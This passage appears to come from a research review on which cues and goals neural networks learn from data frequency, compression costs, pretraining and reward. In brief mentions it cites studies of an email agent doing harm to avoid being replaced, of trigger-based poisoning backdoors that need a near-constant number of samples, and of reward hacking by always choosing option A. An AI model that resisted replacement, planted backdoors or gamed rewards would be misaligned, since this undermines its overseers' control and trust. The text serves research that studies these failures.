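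A strong new cue displaces an old one more easily when the first layer is relatively small. If the new cue's input is twice as large as the old cue's and *c* is 0.001, the same formula gives the new cue 1% of the output at λ = 0, 34% at λ = −0.99 and 89% at λ = −0.9999.

The example also shows how a network could represent a cue without preferring it. The network would learn the new cue if no other cue predicted the label, as in a control task. It would prefer another cue only if that cue also fit the data and had a larger *h*.

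### Four regimes and what they predict

Anguita and colleagues call training *lazy* if the network mostly reweights fixed features and *rich* if it keeps changing the features. Networks tend to rely on fewer cues after rich training than after lazy training, which spreads the weight over many. The last column of the table shows how this applies to cues that fit the fine-tuning data equally well.

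| Regime | When it arises | Predicted reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | λ near −1, γ near 0 | On a few cues that are strong in the fine-tuning data, whether old or new |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | *c* near 0, λ near 1 | Shared among the old cues, with more on those that had larger weights after pretraining |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Large *c* or large γ | Spread over all the cues, old and new |
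| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Small *c* and γ, λ in between | On a few of the old cues |

No setting gives both the strongest preference for few cues and the strongest dependence on pretraining. RoBERTa's preferences changed with more pretraining, which fits the two regimes that depend on pretraining better than the two that do not. Warstadt and colleagues' results do not show which of the two pretraining-dependent regimes is closer to RoBERTa's behavior.

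The best regime depends on how much the two tasks' cues overlap. When the tasks used the same cues, the lazy regime that depends on pretraining had the lowest error. When fine-tuning needed only some of the cues from pretraining, the rich regime that depends on pretraining was best, and when the tasks shared no cues, the rich regime that is nearly independent of pretraining was best. With little pretraining data, the relative size of the layers made hardly any difference because the network had learned too little to reuse. The theory's predicted errors closely matched simulations of the same network.

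Anguita and colleagues also tested the theory on an image network, ResNet-18. They pretrained it on 98 of the 100 classes in a set of small photographs and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for 50 random choices of classes. Accuracy tended to be higher when the earlier layers started with smaller weights, although individual settings did not always rank consistently. After fine-tuning, the last layer used fewer dimensions than before, and nearly all of them came from pretraining, as expected in the rich regime that depends on pretraining. Smaller initial weights in the first layer also generally helped a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic.

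These tests support the theory's account of accuracy, but they did not set cues against each other, so the predictions about reliance remain untested. The tests also did not control how many features the image tasks shared. It is also hard to tell in advance which regime a large network is in. *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (Lippl and Lindsey, 2023), whose theory this one extends, found that shrinking all of a network's weights before fine-tuning improved ResNet-18 but made a vision transformer worse, apparently because the transformer was already reusing a small set of its pretrained features.

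Two more recent results give greater reason for optimism about what fine-tuning can correct. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) proves that, with enough data and strong enough signals, fine-tuning keeps the correct features from pretraining, reverses those with the wrong sign and finds the missing ones before adding any false ones. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that a nonlinear network can learn a missing feature from relatively few examples without disturbing the old ones. But if two cues agree in every example, as in the ambiguous grammar tasks, more data of the same kind cannot help, and the model relies on the cue it preferred before fine-tuning.

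### One training mix, several forecasts

In Warstadt and colleagues' experiments, a model pretrained on 1 billion words would mostly follow grammar after fine-tuning on a set in which 0.3% of the examples are distinguishing, while a model pretrained on 100 million words would mostly follow the surface cue. The cues have the same frequency and reliability in both cases, so no formula based only on frequency and reliability can predict both outcomes.

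Earlier training can also affect which values a model learns from fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about how the model should behave. One copy's documents explained certain cheese preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other's explained them by pro-American values. Both copies then went through identical fine-tuning on chats that expressed those preferences. The first came to prefer cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the second agreed more with pro-American political positions.

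Such documents can also reduce the number of fine-tuning examples a model needs, much as pretraining reduced the need for inoculation. Li and colleagues tested whether a model acting as a company's email agent would do harm to avoid being replaced. After training on documents about its intended behaviour, Qwen 2.5 32B needed about 40 times less fine-tuning data to reach a similar rate of misbehaviour.

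A curve showing how a model's reliance on a cue changes with the share of distinguishing examples is therefore specific to the model researchers measured. To predict what a new model will do, they would have to fine-tune it on several shares, using the cues in question and starting from the checkpoint planned for the real training. They would also need several runs at each share, since McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models differed widely even with the same pretraining and the same fine-tuning data.

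## Coloured digits and the amount of data at which the preferred cue changes

In the grammar experiments, researchers varied the share of distinguishing examples and kept the size of the fine-tuning set fixed. Marty and colleagues instead keep the mix of examples fixed and train networks on increasingly large datasets. The networks' preferred cue changes as the dataset grows, and Marty and colleagues can estimate in advance the size at which this happens.

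Their theory treats training as a problem of compression. As in Voita and Titov's method, a sender transmits *N* labels to a receiver. Here, though, the sender first describes a model that predicts the labels, then sends the information the receiver still needs to turn the predictions into the exact labels. On average, the total for a given model is

total cost = *L* + *N*(*h* + *d*)

*L* is the number of bits needed to describe the model. *h* is the number of bits per label that every model needs because the labels are partly random. *d* is the average number of extra bits per label needed because the model's probabilities differ from the true ones. In the theory, a network ends up with the model that needs the fewest bits in total. *h* is the same for every model, so only *L* and *d* affect the choice.

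The learner pays *L* once but pays *d* for every example. A simple model with mediocre predictions is therefore cheapest on a small dataset, and a complex model with better predictions is cheapest on a large one. Let *L*₁ and *d*₁ be the costs of using an easy cue, and *L*₂ and *d*₂ those of using a harder but more predictive one. The totals are equal when *L*₁ + *Nd*₁ = *L*₂ + *Nd*₂, so the preferred cue changes at

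*N** = (*L*₂ − *L*₁) / (*d*₁ − *d*₂)

In a made-up example, the model that uses the easy cue takes 500 bits and has an excess of 0.30 bits per label. The model that uses the harder cue takes 5,500 bits and has an excess of 0.05. The preferred cue changes at 5,000/0.25 = 20,000 examples. If the easy cue becomes less reliable and its excess rises to 0.55, the change comes at 5,000/0.50 = 10,000. The table gives the totals in bits, leaving out *h*.

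| Examples | Easy cue, excess 0.30 | Easy cue, excess 0.55 | Harder cue, excess 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2,000 | 3,250 | 5,750 |
| 10,000 | 3,500 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 20,000 | 6,500 | 11,500 | 6,500 |
| 40,000 | 12,500 | 22,500 | 7,500 |

The excess depends on the cue's reliability. Suppose that two labels are equally common, that some cue predicts them perfectly, and that the easy cue is present in every example and right with probability *r*, whichever label it points to. The best model that uses only the easy cue then has an excess of

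*H*(*r*) = −*r* log₂ *r* − (1 − *r*) log₂(1 − *r*)

An excess of 0.30 bits corresponds to a reliability of about 95%, and 0.55 bits to about 87%. In the example, lowering the easy cue's reliability by eight percentage points halves the data needed to displace it.

If a cue is present in a share *f* of the examples and the model guesses on the rest, using the cue saves an average of *f*(1 − *H*(*r*)) bits per example compared with guessing on all of them. Frequency and reliability therefore determine how many bits the cue saves per example, and ease of extraction determines how many bits it takes to learn the cue in the first place.

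### Estimating the cost of a model

In theory, *L* is the length of the shortest program that computes the model, which nobody can calculate in general. Listing the network's weights gives far too high a figure. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, point out that a million weights at 32 bits each take 32 megabits. That is about 200 times as many bits as it takes to send all the CIFAR-10 training labels with a code that treats the ten classes as equally likely.

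They instead propose *prequential coding*, the block-by-block method that Voita and Titov later used for their probes. With this method, the sender never transmits weights. The code takes 4.1 kilobits for the 60,000 labels of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, compared with 199 kilobits for guessing.

The prequential code covers the labels and the model together. To isolate the model's part, Marty and colleagues subtract the bits that the finished model would have needed for the same labels:

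*L* ≈ Σ [−log₂ *p*ᵢ(label *i*) + log₂ *p*_N(label *i*)]

Here *p*ᵢ is the network trained on the examples before *i*, and *p*_N is the finished network. *L* is the area between the curve of loss on new examples, plotted against the number of training examples, and the curve's final level. A cue that the network learns from few examples therefore has a low *L*. The harder of the two invented cues in the section on grammar had a total description length of 522 bits for 2,000 labels. Encoding those labels with the finished probe would take 2,000 × 0.0145 = 29 bits, which leaves 493 bits for the model.

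To find the penalty for using one cue, Marty and colleagues shuffle all the other cues across the training images, so only that cue still predicts the label. They then train new networks on larger and larger sets of these images. The networks' loss on images with the original mix of cues gives the penalty per label. Partly trained networks also count as candidates, because a network might learn only the rough outlines of the digits, for example. Outlines carry a lower penalty but predict the label less well. For each *N*, the theory predicts that a model will rely on the cue whose candidate has the lowest penalty.

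This estimate of *L* is not rigorous. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that it is the difference between two upper bounds, which need not be an upper bound itself. The paper also finds that the estimate is typically several times larger than one from a stricter code, although the two correlate well. If the estimate were too large by the same factor for every model, the predicted switch points would be in the right order but too late. The stricter code isn't necessarily the better predictor, though, because the prequential estimate measures how slowly a given network learns a cue, and this may matter more for reliance than the length of the shortest possible description.

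### Digit shape, colour and watermark

The networks classified handwritten digits as below 5 or at least 5, with digit shape as the target cue. The images were 32 by 32 pixels and came from EMNIST, a larger dataset related to MNIST.

Colour was the easy spurious cue. Each image belonged to one of two "environments". In the first, red digits were labelled "at least 5" and green digits "below 5", and in the second the labels were reversed. Colour therefore predicted the label on its own only if one environment was more common than the other.

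The complex cue was a watermark, a pattern of black and white pixels in the image's right-hand column. Each environment had its own bank of *K* random patterns. A watermark alone does not predict the label, but it identifies the environment, and within an environment colour predicts the label perfectly. To use this combination, a network must memorise which environment each of the 2*K* patterns belongs to, so raising *K* makes the cue more complex.

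Marty and colleagues studied two scenarios in detail.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Split between environments | 75% to 25% | 50% to 50% |
| Reliability of digit shape | 100% | 85% |
| Reliability of colour alone | 75% | 50% |
| Reliability of colour and watermark together | no watermark | 100% (*K* = 50) |
| Predicted order of reliance | colour, then shape | shape, then watermark with colour |

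In Scenario B, the experimenters flipped 15% of the labels at random and then chose the colours to match the flipped labels. The target cue was therefore wrong in 15% of the images, while the spurious combination was always right.

In Scenario A, the formula for *H*(*r*) implies that a model that uses only colour leaves at least 0.81 bits per label to transmit, while one that uses shape could leave none. In Scenario B, a model that uses only shape leaves at least 0.61 bits per label, while one that combines watermark and colour could leave none. If networks learned each cue perfectly, the switch point would be the difference in the models' description lengths divided by 0.81 in Scenario A and by 0.61 in Scenario B.

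At each dataset size, Marty and colleagues trained small networks with two hidden layers, starting from random weights. They repeated this ten times for sets of up to 500 images and three times for larger ones. To measure how much the networks relied on each cue, they shuffled one cue at a time across the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell. The observed switch point was the dataset size at which the drop for one cue became larger than the drop for the other.

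In Scenario A, the networks relied on colour when they had little data and on shape when they had more. In Scenario B, their reliance on shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes, and with more data they relied on the watermark instead. Both changes happened close to the predicted dataset sizes.

Marty and colleagues then varied the reliability of the cues and the number of watermark patterns. As the formula predicted, the networks abandoned the simpler cue (colour in Scenario A, shape in Scenario B) earlier when it was less reliable, and took up the watermark later when there were more patterns to memorise. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switch points correlated at 0.976.

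The observed sizes were close to the predicted ones, which a high correlation alone would not guarantee, because the predictions could all be wrong by the same factor. The forecast was real because the experimenters measured each cue's cost in networks that could use only that cue and then predicted how other networks would behave when they could use more than one. This makes the test cleaner than the one on grammar cues, where the measure of ease resembled the outcome it was meant to predict. Each cost estimate requires training many networks from scratch, so Marty and colleagues used only small networks and simple images. Nobody has shown that the same calculation works for a large pretrained model.

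### How more data can bring in a shortcut

The network relies on the simple shortcut when it has less training data than the threshold in scenario A, and on a complex shortcut when it has more than the threshold in scenario B. Between the two thresholds, it relies mainly on the target cue. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the amount of training data can sometimes protect a model from complex shortcuts, contrary to the usual advice to collect as much data as possible.

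This range can be wide, narrow or absent. Suppose the target in the made-up example is the harder cue, which requires 5,500 bits and has an excess of 0.05, and that there is also a third cue with no excess. If the third cue requires 25,500 bits, the learner prefers the target cue from 20,000 examples up to (25,500 − 5,500)/0.05 = 400,000. If the third cue requires only 6,000 bits, the learner switches to it directly from the easy cue at about 18,300 examples, and the target cue never requires the fewest bits in total. Marty and colleagues tested the two scenarios on separate datasets, so they did not show networks passing through all three stages as the data grew.

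A developer could not detect the second switch from ordinary test accuracy. In Scenario B, a network that relies on shape can score at most 85% on held-out images, while one that learns the watermarks can approach 100%. The developer would see steady improvement until the model was tested on images from a new environment.

Adding data can also do harm by making the source of the data a cue. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, trained networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays from one hospital or from two, and tested them on images from both. They measured accuracy in the worst of four groups: patients with and without the disease at each hospital. Adding the second hospital's images lowered this figure in 47 of 108 comparisons. Disease rates differ between hospitals, so the hospital becomes a cue in the combined data, and networks can easily recognise it from the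 images. In 37 of those 47 comparisons, accuracy rose for patients whom a guess based on the hospital would classify correctly and fell for the rest.

The new mix probably caused the worse results, not the larger amount of data. When Compton and colleagues cut the combined sets down to the size of the original ones, the share of comparisons with a worse result rose from 43% to 51%, so the extra images had apparently been helping. In Scenario B, the mix stays the same and the amount of data alone changes the preferred cue, so the X-rays are not direct evidence for that scenario.

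### Gradual switches and overlapping cues

The theory predicts that the learner switches completely from one cue to another, but real networks shift gradually. Marty and colleagues suggest that a hybrid model that uses part of the complex cue and still relies somewhat on the simple one may be best near the switch. Their calculation leaves out such hybrids because each candidate model uses a separate set of cues. In real tasks, many cues are partly predictive and hard to separate, so there may be no single dominant cue and no clear switch point.

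Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, use a similar trade-off but allow for blending. In one of their experiments, small transformers saw sequences of balls drawn from one of several urns and had to predict the next ball. A model could memorise the urns from training and work out which one a sequence came from. Or it could estimate the proportions from the balls drawn so far, which works for any urn. Memorising is more complex but predicts the training sequences better. After *N* training steps, the log-odds in favour of memorising are

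η = γ*N*^(1 − α) × (difference in loss) − (difference in complexity)

The predicted output is a weighted average of the two strategies, in which memorising has the weight σ(η). Setting η to zero gives the switch point:

*N** = [(difference in complexity) / (γ × difference in loss)]^(1/(1 − α))

With α = 0 and γ = 1, this has the same form as the formula of Marty and colleagues. With a larger α, evidence grows more slowly than the amount of data. If α were 0.5, doubling the difference in complexity would quadruple *N**.

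Wurgaft and colleagues used some of their models to fit α, γ and a third parameter that adjusts the measure of complexity, then predicted the outputs of the remaining models. The predictions explained 97% of the variance in a regression task and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the outputs in the urn task. As in Scenario B, the transformers often used the simpler, more general strategy first and the more complex one later.

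The fitted parameters affect how gradual the switch is. In the made-up case where the switch comes at 20,000 examples, each further example adds 0.25 bits of evidence for the harder cue. With α = 0 and γ = 1, that cue's weight would rise from 3% at 19,980 examples to 97% at 20,020. This would look like a jump on a plot, whereas the networks trained on coloured digits changed gradually.

### Proportion or absolute number

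Jha and colleagues could not tell whether their networks needed a fixed share of distinguishing examples (1% of the data) or a fixed number (about 2,000). The switch-point formula gives a theoretical answer. Suppose that the easy cue and the target cue disagree in a share *p* of the examples and that the target cue is always right. Using only the easy cue then takes *H*(*p*) more bits per label, so the switch comes at *N** = (*L*₂ − *L*₁)/*H*(*p*) examples, of which *pN** are distinguishing. The numbers below assume a difference in model length, *L*₂ − *L*₁, of 5,000 bits.

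| Share of distinguishing examples | Training examples at the switch | Distinguishing examples at the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,700 | 1,070 |
| 1% | 61,900 | 620 |
| 0.1% | 438,000 | 440 |

The share falls by a factor of 100, but the number of distinguishing examples falls only by a factor of about 2.4. In this theory, the number therefore predicts when the preferred cue changes much better than the share does. The number falls because a model that follows an almost perfect cue makes very confident predictions, so each exception takes more bits to encode, about 3.3 when exceptions make up 10% of the data and 10 when they make up 0.1%. The calculation assumes that the network does not memorise the exceptions, which may take fewer bits when there are few of them.

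Experiments on language models suggest the same thing. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) implanted a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. This took nearly the same number of documents for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The same pattern held in fine-tuning.

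The theory offers a simple explanation. The trigger is a very rare cue, but it is always right, and the ordinary text contains no evidence against it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a rule saving Δ bits on a share π of the inputs saves only πΔ bits per example on average. Over the whole dataset of *N* examples, however, it saves *N*πΔ bits, which is Δ times the number of examples with the cue. Adding ordinary text lowers π and raises *N* by the same factor, so the total saving does not change. But the number of examples with the cue isn't always all that matters. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), adding clean examples to a fixed set of examples of an unwanted behaviour could strengthen that behaviour.

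A model may learn a set of facts only if they make up a large enough proportion of its training data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on web text mixed with invented biographies. When the biographies made up 20% of the training text, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing about the 320,000 invented people, even after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. It began to learn the biographies when their share rose above about 30%.

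Gu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited capacity. A small model cannot store everything, so training to minimise the average loss uses capacity where it saves the most bits per example. That depends on the share of biographies in the mix, and training for longer on the same mix does not change it. Marty and colleagues set no such limit, since their learner can adopt a model of any complexity given enough data. The two results are compatible if the absolute number of examples matters most when the model has spare capacity, and their proportion matters most when it cannot store everything. A single rule for a trigger takes up far less capacity than 320,000 biographies.

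Pretraining may reduce the number of examples needed. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network has already learned some of the structure it needs, which makes a complex cue easier to use. In the extreme case that Donoway and colleagues describe, the model already has all the candidate rules and only has to identify which one applies. For example, the reply to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and one example may be enough to show which kind of answer the task requires.

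The experiments on grammar cues cannot show whether the number or the proportion of distinguishing sentences mattered, because each study used fine-tuning sets of a single size. Separating the two would require varying the size as well, for example by comparing 100 distinguishing sentences among 10,000 with 100 among 100,000.

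## Goals learned from reward

In the experiments so far, models learned from labels. In reinforcement learning, a model instead learns from a *reward*, a number that scores what it did. Its *policy* is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, such as a move in a game or the next word of a text. Training makes actions that led to high reward more likely. (A later section covers preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers.)

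### Rewarding GPT-2 for the right sentiment

Cruz and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning test of Lovering and colleagues with a reward in place of labels. They used a GPT-2 model already fine-tuned on film reviews. Each prompt was the start of a review with a few characters added to carry the cues, and GPT-2 wrote the continuation. A separate model gave the whole text a score *M* for how positive it was. The reward, which they rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, was

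*M* if the prompt has the target cue, and −*M* if it does not

GPT-2 had to write positive text after prompts with the target cue and negative text after all others. The training algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update. As in the supervised design, a share *p* of the training prompts contained only the spurious cue, and none contained only the target cue.

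| Target cue | Spurious cue | Relative ease of target | Share *p* needed for high reward on spurious-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | Dash at the start | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| High score out of 10 | The word "review" | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | The word "A" | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Dollar sign after a hash sign, if both are present | Hash sign | 1.33 | 0 |
| Dollar sign before a hash sign, if both are present | Hash sign | 1.58 | 0 |
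| Dash at the start | Even number of spaces | 5.64 | 0 |

The broad pattern from supervised learning also holds with reward. GPT-2 needed counterexamples when the target cue was the harder of the two, but not when it was the easier. The order among the three hard pairs is less certain, because the relative ease of the score and film tasks differs by only 0.08 and each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.05.

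The figure of 0.5 for counting spaces probably doesn't mean that GPT-2 learned to count them. At high *p*, its reward on prompts with both cues fell sharply, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to always write negative text. A model that does this earns full reward on every spurious-only test. In training, it is right on (1 + *p*)/2 of the prompts, while a model that follows the spurious cue is right on 1 − *p* of them. Always writing negative text therefore does better once *p* exceeds one third, and at *p* = 0.5 it is right 75% of the time. Cruz and colleagues discarded runs that did badly on prompts with neither cue, but a model that always writes negative text also passes that check.

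In the score task, reward on target-only prompts rose with *p*, and it was high even at *p* = 0 when the dash was the target cue. But in most of the other tasks, training on spurious-only prompts did not teach GPT-2 to respond to the target cue alone. It may have learned a separate response for each kind of prompt it had seen, much as a supervised model can learn to accept only sentences with both cues.

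Cruz and colleagues also trained a small transformer to write rising digits if a prompt had the target cue and falling digits otherwise. When the target cue was "contains a 1", the transformer earned more than 0.9 of the maximum reward with 10% of prompts spurious-only. Lovering and colleagues' supervised network made no errors on this cue with only 0.1% of examples spurious-only. The networks and data differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap suggests that learning from reward may take more counterexamples than supervised learning.

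### When the cue is a goal

In a game, the "cue" can be something the agent pursues. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that remain competent in a new environment but earn little reward there because they pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training. This failure is called *goal misgeneralization*. It differs from a loss of capabilities, where the agent might, for example, just bump into walls in the new environment.

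To make the distinction precise, Langosco and colleagues compare the average probability of the agent's path under many possible goals with its average probability under simple rules for reacting to what is directly in front of the agent. If the goals explain the path better and the reward is low, they call the behaviour goal misgeneralization. In a small grid world, paths to the goal's old location had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the goals and 30 under the rules, where lower values mean a better explanation. For paths of an incapable agent, the figures were 72 and 69, so the rules explained those slightly better.

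The best-known experiment by Langosco and colleagues uses CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts on the left and must get past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end. Such an agent still collects many coins by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The success rate is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent has learned to pursue the coin.

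Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and higher shares reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) instead reports moving the coin a short way in many levels. Agents trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level could then find coins anywhere. This worked less well in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random in a region around the top right corner, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

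It can be hard to say which goal an agent has learned, because its actions and its estimates of future reward may suggest different goals. PPO trains a separate output for each. In CoinRun, the estimate was highest next to the wall at the end of the level, which suggests a goal of reaching the wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, which fits a goal of moving right.

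### How many levels must separate the goals

Langosco and colleagues tested no share between zero and 2%, so their results do not show where the change begins. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained an agent, a mouse in a 13 by 13 maze. They varied the share α of *distinguishing levels*, in which pursuing the wrong goal reduces reward, from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. They then tested the agent on distinguishing levels.

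| Environment | Intended goal | Competing goal | Share at which ordinary training recovers the intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

In ordinary levels of the cheese environments, the cheese is in the corner or on the dish, so the two goals coincide. In distinguishing levels, the cheese can be elsewhere. Ordinary levels of Keys and Chests have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that collects every key wastes time.

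Below these shares, the mouse still did well on ordinary levels but pursued the competing goal in distinguishing ones. To see why training can allow this, suppose the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of the levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the competing goal loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If training stops once the policy is within ε of the best possible average, and α is no larger than ε, training can stop at this policy. This shows only that the outcome is possible, because the argument doesn't account for which goal is easier for the network to learn.

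How easily the mouse could detect the dish also mattered. In the main experiments with the dish, the mouse's input marked the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked the dish only once, ordinary training was fairly robust even at small α, and each additional copy made training more likely to fail. The 1% in the table therefore applies to an input that makes the dish especially easy to detect.

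Longer training also helped somewhat. At α = 0.1%, the mouse gradually stopped pursuing the dish when training continued beyond the usual 200 million steps, up to 1,500 million. The reported batch sizes imply that ordinary training draws roughly 1.6 million levels in 200 million steps, of which about 16,000 are distinguishing at α = 1%. Training for 1,500 million steps at α = 0.1% draws about 12,000 distinguishing levels. These counts are similar, so the absolute number of distinguishing levels may matter here, as it did in the compression theory. At lower shares, extra training brought diminishing returns.

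### Choosing levels by regret

*Regret* is the difference between the reward a policy earns in a level and the most that any policy could earn there:

regret = best possible expected reward − expected reward of the current policy

*Minimax regret* training looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so an adversary that looks for high regret will choose those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is within ε of the best possible reward on any mix of levels from the same space, including mixes that are rare in training.

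They tested two practical versions. Prioritized level replay samples levels from the ordinary training mix, keeps those with the highest estimated regret in a buffer of 4,096, and trains the policy on levels from the buffer. ACCEL also makes small edits to levels in the buffer, such as moving a wall, and keeps edited levels with high regret. In the main experiments, these edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but they could produce more distinguishing levels from existing ones.

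In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method recovered the intended goal at α = 1%, and some did so at lower shares. Ordinary training needed about 10%. When ACCEL could calculate the best possible reward exactly, it was robust in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%.

This happens because these methods raise the effective frequency of rare distinguishing levels. At α = 0.001%, ordinary training in the cheese mazes includes about 16 distinguishing levels in 200 million steps, usually once each. ACCEL samples about as many from the original mix, but it keeps them while their regret is high, trains on them repeatedly and fills its buffer with variants. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that the share of distinguishing levels among those the methods selected was well above α in nearly every case. If the policy learns the intended goal, regret on those levels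 falls and the methods no longer prioritize them.

The exception was Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it used a more realistic estimate of regret. The best possible reward is usually unknown, so this estimate uses the highest reward the agent has ever earned in that level. High reward is hard to earn by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate can understate how badly the agent is doing. At α = 0, regret selection has no distinguishing levels to amplify, and ACCEL succeeded only when its edits could create them.

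These results strongly demonstrate that frequency affects which goal an agent learns, because the methods change which levels the agent trains on without changing the reward. The results also depend on the reward being correct in rare levels. A developer who has never thought about cheese outside the corner may not have a reliable reward for it.

### How a policy shapes its own training data

The designer has less control over the training data in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, where they decide how often each kind of example appears. They can still decide how often each kind of level appears, but the policy affects what happens in it. Langosco and colleagues note that updating the policy therefore shifts the training distribution. A mouse that heads straight for the corner seldom reaches cheese elsewhere, so it gets little evidence that the reward comes from the cheese.

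A single choice shows how much this can matter. Let *q* = σ(*s*) be the probability of the right action, where *s* is the model's score for it. With a label, training increases ln *q*, which has a slope of 1 − *q*. With a reward of 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one, training increases the expected reward *q*, which has a slope of *q*(1 − *q*). So

push from reward = *q* × push from a label

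Suppose 1% of episodes are distinguishing and the policy takes the right action in 5% of them. These episodes then have as much influence as labelled examples that make up 0.05% of the training data. PPO rescales its updates and rewards some variety in the actions, so the real factor will differ. But the calculation suggests why a policy that has settled on the wrong goal can be hard to correct with a few good levels. It may also help explain GPT-2's collapse in the task with spaces, since Cruz and colleagues note that supervised models made far fewer errors of this kind.

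An early lead can also grow. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that follows policy *i* with probability *w*ᵢ, where training changes only these probabilities. If two policies both earn the highest possible reward and a third earns less, training shifts the ratio between the two best policies' probabilities further in favour of whichever started higher.

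For example, suppose a model starts out pursuing the corner 20% of the time, the cheese 10% of the time, and neither the remaining 70% of the time. In training, the cheese is always in the corner, so pursuing either goal earns a reward of 1, and failure earns 0. By the time failures have fallen to 1%, the equations give the corner about 92.5% and the cheese about 6.5%. The ratio has grown from 2 to about 14, although no episode rewarded the corner more than the cheese. Training on labels would move this mixture along the same path, but faster, so the growing lead is not specific to reward. Training on reward differs in that an episode changes the model only weakly when the policy rarely does the right thing in it.

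### Goals left over from earlier training

Pretraining affected which grammar cues RoBERTa preferred, and earlier goals have a similar effect on game agents. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to find objects with a particular colour and shape in mazes. They trained some agents on one goal and others on two in sequence. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

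The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. In a subset of 108 agents, a single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs left out of the fit. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but in an earlier test by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so the preferred cue again depends on the setting.

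Brown and Young predict these preferences by giving each feature a value and assuming that an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until the goal reaches a fixed total, which can be set to 1. If colour and shape are equally easy to learn and all values start at zero, training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" 0.5 each. Suppose the next goal is a black cross. It already has a value of 0.5 from its shape, so training has only 0.5 left to add and splits it equally:

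| Feature | After the red cross | After the black cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cross | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Black | 0 | 0.25 |

The agent now values red twice as much as black, although its latest goal was black. In the experiments, too, old values persisted, and a feature shared by both goals kept the new feature from gaining much value, as in gradient starvation. The full model also learns how salient each feature is and how much agents confuse features. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one goal, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two.

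That is a forecast of goals from training history, but a limited one. A version that ignored the order of the goals did nearly as well, and each agent had only one random seed. Brown and Young also varied which goals the agents had, but not the share of episodes in which two goals conflicted.

### Language models and the missing range of shares

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, ran a close parallel to the coin experiment. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on multiple-choice maths questions whose correct answer was always option A. The reward was accurate every time, but always choosing A earned as much as solving the problems. On questions with shuffled options, Llama 3.1 8B then chose A 94% of the time and was right 31% of the time. After training on shuffled options,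 it was right 82% of the time. Larger Qwen 2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems after training on the same data.

Some models still worked out the right number but then chose A, so they had kept at least some of their ability to do the maths while choosing answers by position. A language model judge found this mismatch in 66% of Qwen 2.5 3B's answers, and a stricter check of the final number found it in 19%.

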